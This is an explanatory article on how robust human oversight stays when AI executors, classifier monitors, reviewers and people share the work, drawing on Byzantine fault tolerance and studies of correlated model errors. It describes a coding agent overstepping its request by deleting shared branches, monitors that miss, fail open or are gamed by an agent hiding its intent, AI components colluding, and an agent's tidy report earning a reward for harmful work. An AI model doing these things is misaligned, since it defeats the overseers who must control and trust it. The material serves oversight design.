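# Robustness of human oversight when monitoring, approval and execution are split among AI components and people

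## What does it mean to split oversight among AI components and people?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and intervene when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity assigned to particular people. By this definition, oversight succeeds if harms become rarer or milder.

AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps, strain this arrangement because a single session can produce hundreds of actions, and few people will read them all carefully. Developers have responded by giving software some of the oversight work. One model acts, another checks its actions, a person reviews the doubtful cases, and users' ratings may shape the next version of the model. How much a person can still prevent then depends on several parts, most of which are not people.

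### A coding agent and its checks

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". (Branches are parallel versions of a software project that people can work on separately.) The agent lists the branches, including those on the team's shared server, and proposes a command to delete every branch whose name matches a pattern. Before the command runs, a second model, a classifier, compares it with the request. If the classifier passes the command, it runs. If the classifier keeps blocking, the software stops and asks the developer. Later the software asks the developer to rate the session, and the rating helps train the next model.

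The agent is the *executor*, which carries out actions. The classifier is a *monitor*, which inspects actions and flags or blocks some of them. The *approver*, which can be the developer or another model, must consent before an action runs. The *gate* holds the command back until the approver consents. It is usually ordinary code and easy to forget, but without it the command would already be running when the monitor's warning appeared. The developer provides feedback by rating the session.

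Most of this has happened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the branch deletion, which comes from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode a classifier decides instead, so one component is both monitor and approver. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and passes the decision to the user, which is an *escalation*. If no person is present, it ends the process. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for most subscribers in August, and by November it applied to interactive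 terminal sessions on every plan.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a similar way. It acts freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and has to ask before it reaches outside. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how the request goes to a separate reviewer agent, which returns a decision and a reason. They explain that OpenAI keeps the two agents apart because training the main agent to finish the task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer has a narrower job, and developers can test and improve a separate decision more easily.

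They also give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. Of the seven it denies, four end with the agent finding a safer route and three reach the user. A person in such a system still makes the final decision, but only on the three actions in 10,000 that the other parts pass along.

There can also be fewer people than human roles. In the example, the developer writes the request, answers the escalation and rates the result. Gaube and colleagues note that the humans in their framework are roles, not individuals, so one person may fill several. If the developer has forgotten that colleagues keep branches on the same server, that gap in knowledge will affect the request, the approval and the rating. Engineers call a single fault that makes several parts fail together a *common cause*.

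### Stopping an action and changing later behaviour

A block and a rating both return a judgement to the system, but a block stops the current command. A rating cannot restore branches that are already gone, and any effect it has is on a later model, which other people will use on other projects.

The framework of Gaube and colleagues separates a *task layer*, which here includes the coding work, the agent and the developer who uses it, from an *oversight layer*, which monitors the task layer and can intervene in it. The oversight layer usually needs to be divided further into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Real-time oversight halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many outputs together and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The developer who answers an escalation does real-time oversight,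 while an engineer who studies a month of wrongly approved deletions and rewrites the classifier's instructions does systemic oversight.

Overseers in every layer go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and reads it correctly. Intervening takes authority, skill and an option that is still feasible at that moment. For example, a developer who sees one line of a deletion command has full authority to intervene but may not know whose branches the pattern matches.

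The classifier fits this scheme awkwardly. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as something people do and treat warning software as technology that supports them, but a classifier that approves hundreds of actions without human review does more than support them. The most natural reading is that people now oversee in real time only the actions the classifier escalates, and that most of the human judgement has moved to the systemic layer, where people write the classifier's policy and measure its mistakes. Gaube and colleagues allow for this when they concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

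The use of ratings in training varies between products, even within one company. Anthropic's *Data usage* rules out training on answers to the survey that asks Claude Code users how a session is going. But Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that if users of the company's commercial products send feedback with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, Anthropic may train on their chats and coding sessions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own model, turns users' interactions with the model into *reward signals*, the scores that training pushes a model to increase, and produces a new version every five hours. A thumbs-up is a *satisfaction signal*, a measure of how pleased people are that a system takes as an input. When it becomes a reward signal, a wrong reward changes the model for everyone and no gate can stop it, whereas a wrong block only makes one developer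 retry.

Some writers would call the block control rather than oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use *control* for operational measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. They use *oversight* for reviewing what happened or setting policy, which serves to detect and repair failures and create incentives to avoid the next one. By these definitions, the gate and the classifier are control, and the incident log is oversight. Gaube and colleagues count both as oversight.

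The difference depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with a human quality inspector. The inspector can be described as overseeing the line from outside, or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. The coding agent and its classifier can be described in the same two ways. Manheim and Homewood insist that the choice affects how an organisation manages the system in practice. This seems right, because a company that counts the classifier as part of the product will test it as a product feature and may forget to ask who oversees the whole system. The wider usage of Gaube and colleagues suits split systems better, since the same developer may stop one command and review another within a minute. But the narrower usage comes with a useful warning that a person whose job is to confirm a decision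 the software has in effect already made supplies only "a veneer of human oversight".

### The open agency model

The case for splitting roles predates these products. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, set it out in 2023 as the *open agency model*. He was arguing against a view that had long dominated AI safety. In that view, one powerful agent has its own goals, makes its plans internally and carries them out, while people outside it hope that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what they intend.

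In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt. Several generative models draft competing plans, and other models criticise and compare them. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a schedule and within a budget. Independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement of the model, has people choose the plan, with AI advisers that compete to find problems.

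Drexler argues that the separation makes imperfect alignment methods more effective and their failures less catastrophic, though he does not promise that the parts will be trustworthy. In his account, a planning model that receives its goal as a prompt has no standing goal to defend when people change their minds. A plan that passes between components must be written down, so other components can read it and, with some caveats, so can people. A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Tasks with limits on time and money leave less scope for schemes to gain power. People can also keep adjusting a varied set of systems, whereas they might get only one chance to set the goals of a single dominant agent.

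Drexler doesn't want to divide the roles this way for every task, since a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game. But building a factory or developing a drug already requires many skills over a long time, and merging the planning, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks. Today's coding agents divide the roles only partly. One model plans and executes the clean-up, and only the checking is separate. The developer occasionally rules on a single command, whereas the humans in Drexler's proposal choose among whole plans.

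In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, objected to an earlier version of the idea, in which separate AI services each handle a fragment of a large problem. He argued that either the services lack what is central to intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the entire alignment problem. Soares was answering his own paraphrase of Drexler, and warned that he might have misrepresented the people he discussed. His objection has force in the coding example, because putting a classifier next to the agent does not change how capable the agent is.

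Drexler accepts the premise in his 2023 text. He describes an open agency in terms of roles and relationships, and says that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. His case therefore rests on limits to what each component may do and on how much the others can see, rather than on the components being weak. Soares is right to object to the hope that dividing a system makes its components harmless, but his dilemma is much weaker against a design that assumes the components are dangerous and tries to contain them. Soares also worries that undivided systems will become dangerous before divided ones can help. No arrangement of roles answers that worry, because it is about which kind of system arrives first.

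Containment works only if the AI components do not collude against the people they serve. If an executor and a monitor would both do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, and both are capable enough to work that out, a second monitor may join them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* answers this objection by arguing that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. Collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely and observe one another's moves over many rounds, especially if the scheme can survive a defector. Designers can make it fragile by using many dissimilar systems with opposed objectives, narrow channels between them and one-off decisions, so that a single honest report spoils the scheme. Drexler adds that good engineering already favours these conditions, since anyone who wants reliable answers will want several different critics.

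That is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it does not show that any given product meets the conditions, and the coding tools meet few of them. They typically have two AI components. In Codex, the reviewer is a Codex agent that interacts with the executor repeatedly in a session, and the executor receives the reviewer's reasons after each denial. However, Anthropic strips the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads, leaving only the user's messages and the proposed actions. This is the kind of narrow channel Drexler recommends. For current systems, the more pressing danger is probably that two models with similar training may overlook the same thing without any cooperation.

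### Silent, mistaken and gamed parts

The *robustness* of split oversight is how much protection remains when one part stops responding or makes a mistake, or when someone games it. A rough way to picture it is to count how many of 100 dangerous commands the system stops when every part works, then break one part and count again.

Suppose the classifier stops 83 of the 100, but its server then times out while the branch deletion is waiting. A gate that *fails open* lets commands through when no verdict comes, so the count drops from 83 to zero. A gate that *fails closed* holds them, which stops all 100 but also every harmless command in the queue. Anthropic's Claude Code fails closed, denying an action if the server returns no verdict on it. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session begins in manual mode, so the person becomes the approver again and protection depends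 on their attention. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is dangerous.

People can also fail to respond. If the developer is at lunch when the escalation arrives, the same choice arises at the gate. It is harder to notice when the people who give ratings don't respond, because training continues on the ratings of those who did.

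An erring part returns an answer, and the answer is wrong. For a monitor the two errors are the miss, a dangerous action it lets through, and the *false alarm*, a safe action it blocks. Anthropic measured both. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the full classifier had a *miss rate* of 17%, which is where the 83 comes from. That is about nine cases, few enough that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 10% and 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions it raised false alarms 0.4% of the time. A quicker first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. (These figures belong to a classifier running on the model Sonnet 4.6; the default has since moved to Sonnet 5.)

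In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In the branch example, it would recognise a mass deletion but treat "clean up old branches" as permission to carry it out on the shared server. This mistake is harder to spot than a timeout because a wrong approval looks the same as a correct one until someone notices that a branch is missing.

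Gaming differs from error in that an outside attacker or the executor itself shapes a part's input to get a particular answer. Trębacz and colleagues report that deliberate attacks on Auto-review, by people and automated tools, found cases in which it approved commands without the user's approval. They also decline to present it as protection against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model might make a request that looks benign, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer sees nothing.

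Gaming also makes the arithmetic unreliable. Anthropic's 17% figure describes an agent that was trying to help and went too far. A gamed monitor can let through precisely the commands that matter and still catch the rest, so its record looks as good as before. Feedback can be gamed too. If an agent reports a tidy, finished job, a developer who has not yet noticed what is missing may rate it well, and if that rating becomes a reward signal, training will favour the deletion. Designers of fault-tolerant computers plan for an even worse case, the *Byzantine fault*, in which a component may behave arbitrarily and even send different messages to different parts of the system.

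## What do fault-tolerant computer systems teach about such oversight?

The standard way to tolerate a faulty computer is to run several copies of it, called replicas, and act only when enough of them agree. The number of replicas needed depends on how badly a faulty one may behave. Computer scientists worked out these numbers decades ago, and some designers of AI oversight now use them. This approach is partly sound, but the theorems cover components that break the communication protocol, and an AI reviewer can follow the protocol fully and still approve the wrong command.

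### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

A replica with a *crash fault* works correctly until it stops, and then sends nothing. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, recounts how a group at MIT designed a system for this case in the 1980s, when machines crashed fairly often. To survive f crashes, the system must be able to finish a request while f replicas are silent. But the silent replicas may only be slow, and f of those that answered may crash a moment later. At least f + 1 replicas therefore have to record the request, so that one of them still has it. Together with the f silent ones, that makes 2f + 1 replicas, or three to survive a single crash.

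A Byzantine replica may do anything. It might confirm a change and then discard it or, if it coordinates the other replicas, tell some to run one request and the rest to run a different one instead. Liskov points out that the interesting cases are those where nobody can tell that a message is bad just by looking at it. In the coding example, a classifier has a crash fault if its server times out, and a Byzantine fault if it writes "blocked" in the log but sends "allowed" to the gate.

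Tolerating Byzantine faults takes more replicas, and Castro and Liskov (1999) explain why in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Suppose up to f of n replicas are Byzantine. All f may refuse to answer, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f replicas. But the f silent replicas may be honest ones whose messages are late. In that case, f of the answers received may come from Byzantine replicas, leaving only n − 2f honest answers. The honest answers must outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be at least 3f + 1.

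### Four participants and one fault

For one Byzantine fault, the formula gives four participants. Suppose four reviewers vote on the branch deletion, and a decision to allow or block it needs three matching votes. The number of matching votes required is called the *quorum*. One part of the system cannot receive a valid decision to allow while another receives a valid decision to block, because any two groups of three drawn from four reviewers share at least two members. At most one of these is faulty, so at least one honest reviewer would have had to vote both ways, which an honest reviewer does not do. If the faulty reviewer doesn't vote, the other three can still reach a decision. In general, any two groups of 2f + 1 drawn from 3f + 1 reviewers share at least f + 1 members, which is one more than the number that can be faulty.

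With one fewer reviewer, only A, B and C remain. Since one of them may be silent, any two must be able to decide. Suppose B is faulty and the connection between A and C is slow. B tells A "allow" and tells C "block". If A favours allowing and C favours blocking, each sees two matching votes, its own and B's, and hears nothing from the third reviewer, so each acts. The two honest reviewers have now made opposite decisions. Signatures would not have prevented this, because B can sign both votes, and A and C discover the contradiction only when they compare them. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) builds a proof from comparisons of this kind, between "worlds" that look the same to some participants.

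*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its name. Its version does not depend on late messages. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of these generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

In the branch deletion example, suppose a lead monitor sends its verdict to three servers, each with its own copy of the branches. Each server forwards the verdict it received to the other two, then follows the majority. If the monitor works correctly, it sends "block" to all three. Suppose server 3 is faulty and reports that it received "allow". Server 1 then has "block" from the monitor, "block" from server 2 and "allow" from server 3, so it blocks, and server 2 does the same. Now suppose only the monitor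 is faulty, and it sends "allow" to server 1 and "block" to the others. After the exchange, each server has one "allow" and two "blocks", so all three block. A faulty monitor can still determine which verdict wins, but it cannot make the servers do different things.

The method fails with two servers. Server 1 may receive "block" from the monitor and a report from server 2 that the monitor sent "allow". Roughgarden (2021) explains that an honest participant may be able to tell that one of the other two is faulty but not which, since either could be making the other look faulty. Lamport and colleagues extend this result to groups of any size. If a method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could each simulate m of them and cope with a single traitor, which is impossible.

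The exception is when the generals can sign their orders unforgeably. Three are then enough to cope with one traitor, because a commander who signs two different orders can be caught. That solution needs a known limit on how long a message can take. Castro and Liskov's system also signs its messages but still needs 3f + 1 replicas, because it has to stay consistent when messages arrive arbitrarily late. Split oversight usually resembles this harder case, since the classifier may run on a distant server and the person who has to approve may be away.

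### The tally and the gate

Suppose a short script collects the four reviewers' verdicts and passes the result to the gate. If the script has a bug that counts a timeout as an approval, or an attacker controls it, four honest refusals won't stop the command. The 3f + 1 bound covers the voters, not the script. As an invented example, suppose the four reviewers together let through one dangerous command in 10,000, and the script misreports the result for one in 1,000. The system then lets through about one dangerous command in 900, and ten more reviewers would hardly change that.

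Castro and Liskov avoid a central vote counter. Liskov summarises the principle as "we can trust the group but not the individuals". Each replica sends its signed reply directly to the client (the program that made the request), which waits for f + 1 matching replies from different replicas. Because at most f replicas are faulty, at least one of these replies comes from a non-faulty replica. Each replica also counts the votes itself and can show the others a *certificate*, a set of matching signed messages that they can check.

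An oversight system can copy some of this. The gate can require the signed verdicts and check them itself instead of accepting a summary. A developer answering an escalation can see each reviewer's verdict and reason instead of a single green tick computed by other software.

The gate is harder to replicate. In a replicated file service, every replica carries out the request on its own copy of the files, so a faulty replica corrupts only its own copy and the others outvote it. The team has only one shared server, so whichever component finally runs the deletion is a single point of failure. If that component acts without the required approvals, the vote provides no protection. (Whether it should block the deletion when votes are missing is a separate choice.) The best available solution is probably to keep the gate small, because short, ordinary code that checks signatures is much easier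 to test than a language model.

### AI models as replicas

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to use AI models as the replicas. Instead of relying on one model to be safe, a designer runs 3f + 1 of them on the same input and acts only on what a quorum supports. Four models would tolerate one arbitrary failure, and three of them would have to agree before, say, a robot carried out a command. Models word their answers differently, so the designer first reduces the outputs to a common set of options, such as a list of high-level actions. A supervisor can restart or replace a model that the others keep outvoting.

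deVadoss and Artzt take as their precedent the Space Shuttle, whose flight control system ran four computers in step and outvoted any that disagreed. All four ran the same software, and a single design bug could have affected them all, so a fifth computer carried independently written software as a backup. deVadoss and Artzt likewise want the models to differ in architecture, training data and supplier. They concede that the guarantee is void if one flaw affects more than f models at once, and that models with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. The paper makes a case for trying the design but contains no experiments showing that it works.

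The analogy is weakest on Castro and Liskov's requirement that replicas be deterministic. Honest replicas that start in the same state and process the same requests must produce the same result, so a client can safely ignore a reply that differs from the rest. Two honest language models can easily disagree about whether "clean up old branches" covers the shared server, so if one model out of four dissents, it may be faulty or it may be the only one that understood the request.

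In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a car's five decision modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The dissenting module is wrong in this case, but if it were right, the vote would have suppressed the only warning. They note that a voting rule can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. This is a serious objection to plain majority voting in oversight, where a missed danger usually does more harm than an unnecessary pause.

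They also criticise a lone monitor as a single point of failure, yet one of the ways they offer to count the votes is a dedicated voting component, which is also a single point of failure. Their alternative, in which the models exchange votes among themselves, avoids this problem. Replication also adds more overhead with language models than in ordinary computing. The replicated file service that Castro and Liskov built took only 3% longer than a standard one to complete a benchmark. With language models, most of the computation is in the model calls, so four models need about four times the computation of one.

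### Six faulty agents out of seven

Under the classical bound, seven participants can tolerate at most two Byzantine faults, but one experiment seems to break this bound. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, describes a method that finds the right answer when six of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty.

The method gives each agent's answer to a question a confidence score. In one version, the agent states its own confidence, between 0 and 1. In the other, a small classifier called a probe uses the model's internal activations to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. An agent then adopts the answer of a connected neighbour whose confidence is higher than its own. The method selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break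 ties. With the probe, it selected the right answer in every round of the main test, in all seven network arrangements.

But the faults were mild, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that tried to answer the question. GPT-3.5-turbo served as the faulty agents alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and in the probe version Llama 3 served as the faulty agents alongside Llama 3.1. The attack strategies that Zheng and colleagues list differ only in where they place the weaker models in the network. In none of them does an agent send conflicting messages to its neighbours or misstate its confidence. In the arithmetic test with stated confidence, between 59% and 70% of the agents' initial answers were right, depending on the network. Since only one agent in seven counted as honest, the faulty ones must have been right more than half the time.

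The tasks were also easy to judge. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions from each of three sets, covering school arithmetic, common sense, and whether a question is safe to answer. (One of the safety questions asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, which is harmless.) They picked questions on which a stronger model does well and a weaker one does badly. With only ten questions per set, a method that failed on a quarter of such questions would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen.

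The results depend heavily on the confidence score. When the agents stated their own confidence, the method found the right answer to the safety questions in only 20% to 40% of rounds. With the probe, it selected the right answer even in a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, where only two of the seven agents ended up with that answer. This was possible because the last step compares the scores of all the agents and follows the highest average. That step and the probe both have to work, and neither is among the seven agents that might be faulty.

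This is why the result does not contradict the classical bound. The theorem allows faulty participants to do anything, including claiming complete confidence in a false answer, which a rule that follows confidence would then accept. Zheng and colleagues get past the bound by adding a trusted signal about which answers are correct, which the theorem does not assume. The theorem also guarantees success against every possible behaviour of the faulty participants, whereas the experiment measures success against a few.

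Zheng and colleagues studied a different problem from Lamport and colleagues. Lamport's generals have to agree with one another, and Lamport and colleagues remark that the problem is vacuous when there are fewer than m + 2 generals for m traitors. Seven agents with six traitors fall below that threshold, because the single honest agent has nobody to agree with. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a group can pick out its best-informed member, which is useful where confidence tracks correctness. But the classifier that mistakes "clean up old branches" for consent to delete shared ones may well be confident in that reading.

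### Reviewers that follow the protocol and are wrong

This classifier also answers on time, sends the same verdict to everyone and signs it correctly, so it has no fault by the standards of classical fault tolerance. Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge, in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), call this kind of failure an *epistemic fault*, meaning a wrong judgement by a participant that fully complies with the protocol. "Honest" in their title refers only to that compliance.

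In one example, several AI reviewers consider whether to give a software account write access to a live system that it could previously only inspect. They all receive the same request and evidence, and each casts one signed vote before the deadline. The voting works perfectly, but enough reviewers approve the change for it to go through, and it breaks a boundary meant to keep parts of the system apart.

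Counting every mistaken reviewer as Byzantine, which He and Yu accept as a sound precaution, helps only while no more than f reviewers are mistaken at a time, and one misleading document can fool them all. If one of the four reviewers is Byzantine and approves everything, two honest reviewers who make the same mistake are enough to complete the quorum of three. Requiring all four approvals would prevent this, but the Byzantine reviewer could then stop all work by staying silent.

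He and Yu therefore add two separate limits to the usual f: how many honest reviewers may endorse the same bad action, and how much honest support a good action may lose to wrong refusals, abstentions and timeouts. They argue that no reweighting of 3f + 1 can cover both, because coinciding mistakes threaten safety while scattered ones mostly delay the work.

The founders of the field saw this limit. Lamport and colleagues wrote that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution can only ensure that every processor uses the same value. They proposed using several input devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. Castro and Liskov said that their method cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas.

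They also noted that a faulty client can write garbage into a shared file, and that their main protection against this is access control, which decides who may do what. The branch deletion is an example. An agent with permission to change the repository sends a well-formed command, and even a perfectly fault-tolerant service would delete the branches from every copy.

### He and Yu's structural cut

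Counting reviewers overstates safety if they go wrong together because they rely on the same source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the underlying faults instead. The designer first lists the faults to guard against, such as a stale data feed, a corrupted document or a broken tool, and adds one private fault for each reviewer that affects nobody else. For each fault, the designer then identifies the reviewers it can reach through the information they use. These reviewers form the fault's domain.

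The next step is to identify the smallest groups of reviewers whose approvals are enough to authorise the action. The *structural epistemic cut* is the smallest number of listed faults that together reach every member of at least one such group. A cut of 1 means that a single fault could be the common cause of all the approvals an action needs.

Suppose an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the five read the same stale data feed. That one fault affects all three, and their approvals are enough to authorise the action, so the cut is 1 even though there are five reviewers. If only two reviewers read the feed, a second fault would have to affect a third reviewer, and the cut would be 2. If no fault affected more than one reviewer, the cut would be 3, the maximum for a three-approval rule.

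He and Yu prove a general rule for any vote in which m of q reviewers have to approve. Let h(s) be the largest number of reviewers that any s of the listed faults can reach together. The cut is then the smallest s for which h(s) is at least m, because any m reviewers can authorise the action and so only the number of reviewers reached matters. A designer who wants a cut of at least k has to check that no k − 1 faults can together reach m reviewers. As a quick estimate, if no single fault reaches more than r reviewers, the cut is at least m divided by r, rounded up, and it is never more than m.

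The same reasoning shows why adding voters does not help while the threshold stays fixed. If 95 reviewers joined the original five, each with a separate source of information, but the action still needed only three approvals, the three reviewers with the stale feed could still authorise it, so the cut would still be 1. New voters can create new ways to collect three approvals but cannot remove old ones, so the cut stays the same or falls.

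Raising the threshold can help. If four of the original five reviewers have to approve, the cut rises to 2, but two silent reviewers, rather than three, can then hold up a safe action. Adding two reviewers who have their own sources, and requiring five approvals out of seven, raises the cut to 3. The other fix is to give the existing reviewers separate evidence. Suppose classifiers from three companies all assess the branch deletion from the user's request and the list of branch names. Neither source shows who is using the branches, so the cut is 1 however different the models are. Having one classifier check the server for who last changed each branch would probably help more than adding a fourth company's model.

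The cut measures exposure to faults, and an exposed reviewer may still notice that the data look old. He and Yu prove that the number of faults needed to cause an unsafe approval is at least the cut, given three assumptions. Approving an unsafe action must always count as a wrong judgement. Every wrong approval must trace back to at least one fault on the list that has occurred. And the map of which fault reaches which reviewer must include every real connection.

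The last two assumptions are strong. In one of He and Yu's examples, two reviewers must both approve and each queries a different service, which gives a cut of 2. Both services turn out to read the same database, so the cut drops to 1. Discoveries like this can lower the cut but never raise it, so a high cut may just mean that nobody has looked very hard. They acknowledge this and add that forged records of where information came from, a wrong safety policy, or a change in the world between the review and the action can also defeat the measure.

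They also design a controller that applies the cut while a system is running. After a vote to approve, the controller reconstructs which information each reviewer used and treats unknown dependencies as shared. It refuses the action if the cut is below a set minimum. This is a sensible use of the idea, but it puts one more component between the vote and the command. If the controller fails or works from false records, it has the same weakness as the vote-counting script.

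The evidence for all this is mathematical derivations and simulations. In the main simulation, He and Yu gave three reviewers an unsafe action to judge while a fault corrupted one source of evidence. The table shows how often the group approved the action.

| Reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
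| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The contrast is striking, but the simulation used no language models. The simulated reviewers err at random, with probabilities that He and Yu chose, and "different models" is only a label on them. The simulation confirms that the program behaves as the mathematics predicts, but it cannot show whether a real model from another company would have caught the stale data.

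To find that out, He and Yu have specified 120 tasks for real models, 80 of them unsafe, but they have not yet reported any results from models. In one task, the proposed action is to delete a copy of a database that a monitoring feed wrongly reports as idle, while two other sources show that people are still using it. The simulated comparison also leaves out faults in the model. It gives three copies of one model with separate evidence a cut of 2 under the two-of-three rule, but a flaw in that model would affect all three and bring the cut back to 1.

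## Do AI checkers make independent mistakes?

He and Yu chose how often their simulated reviewers would be wrong at the same time. For real models, researchers have to measure this rate, and the value of a second monitor depends largely on it.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and an action gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the second monitor stops 90% of what the first missed, and 1% of dangerous actions get through. If they tend to miss the same actions, more get through. The usual measure of this tendency is the correlation φ (phi), which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 if both monitors always miss the same actions. For two monitors with miss rate p, the share of dangerous actions that both miss is p² + φp(1−p). With p = 0.1 and φ = 0.39, that is 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%, so the second monitor stops only about 55%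 of what the first missed.

The 10% in this illustration is invented, and the 0.39 comes from a study of language models on a different task, described below. But the formula holds for any two checks with equal miss rates, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the version for unequal ones: p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)). The share that gets past both checks can't exceed the smaller miss rate. If one monitor misses 10% and the other 5%, between 0.5% (independent mistakes) and 5% (complete overlap) may get past both. So a company can know each monitor's miss rate and still not know how well the pair works.

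### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run, and the system uses the majority's output. The method should be very reliable if the teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption on 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

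Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026).

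One of the shared mistakes was about when three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear, and the students had been told not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same place. They limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied, and said only that voting may deliver less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some advocates of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

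*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, of which 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. An analysis on Shape of Code found between 424 and 426 joint failures within each language. Nearly the same inputs caused joint failures in all three languages, so writing in a different language added almost no protection.

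Using different models helps more than using one model repeatedly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models and simulated majority votes. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement there would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the improvement possible with independent failures.

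### Which models share their mistakes

A monitor gives verdicts instead of writing programs, so evidence about how models answer questions is more relevant. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

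Comparison with random picking shows little, because some wrong answers are plausible to everybody. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models shared more of their errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for those factors. This is a problem for oversight, because anyone choosing a monitor will want an accurate one. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) describes the same tendency in AI monitors, which become more alike as they become more competent, so combining them helps less.

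Different brand names are also an unreliable sign that models make independent mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained little independent checking from the second.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade another's. The grader marked a wrong answer correct if it had chosen the same one, so graders inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. OpenAI's Auto-review, in which one Codex agent reviews another, may have a similar bias.

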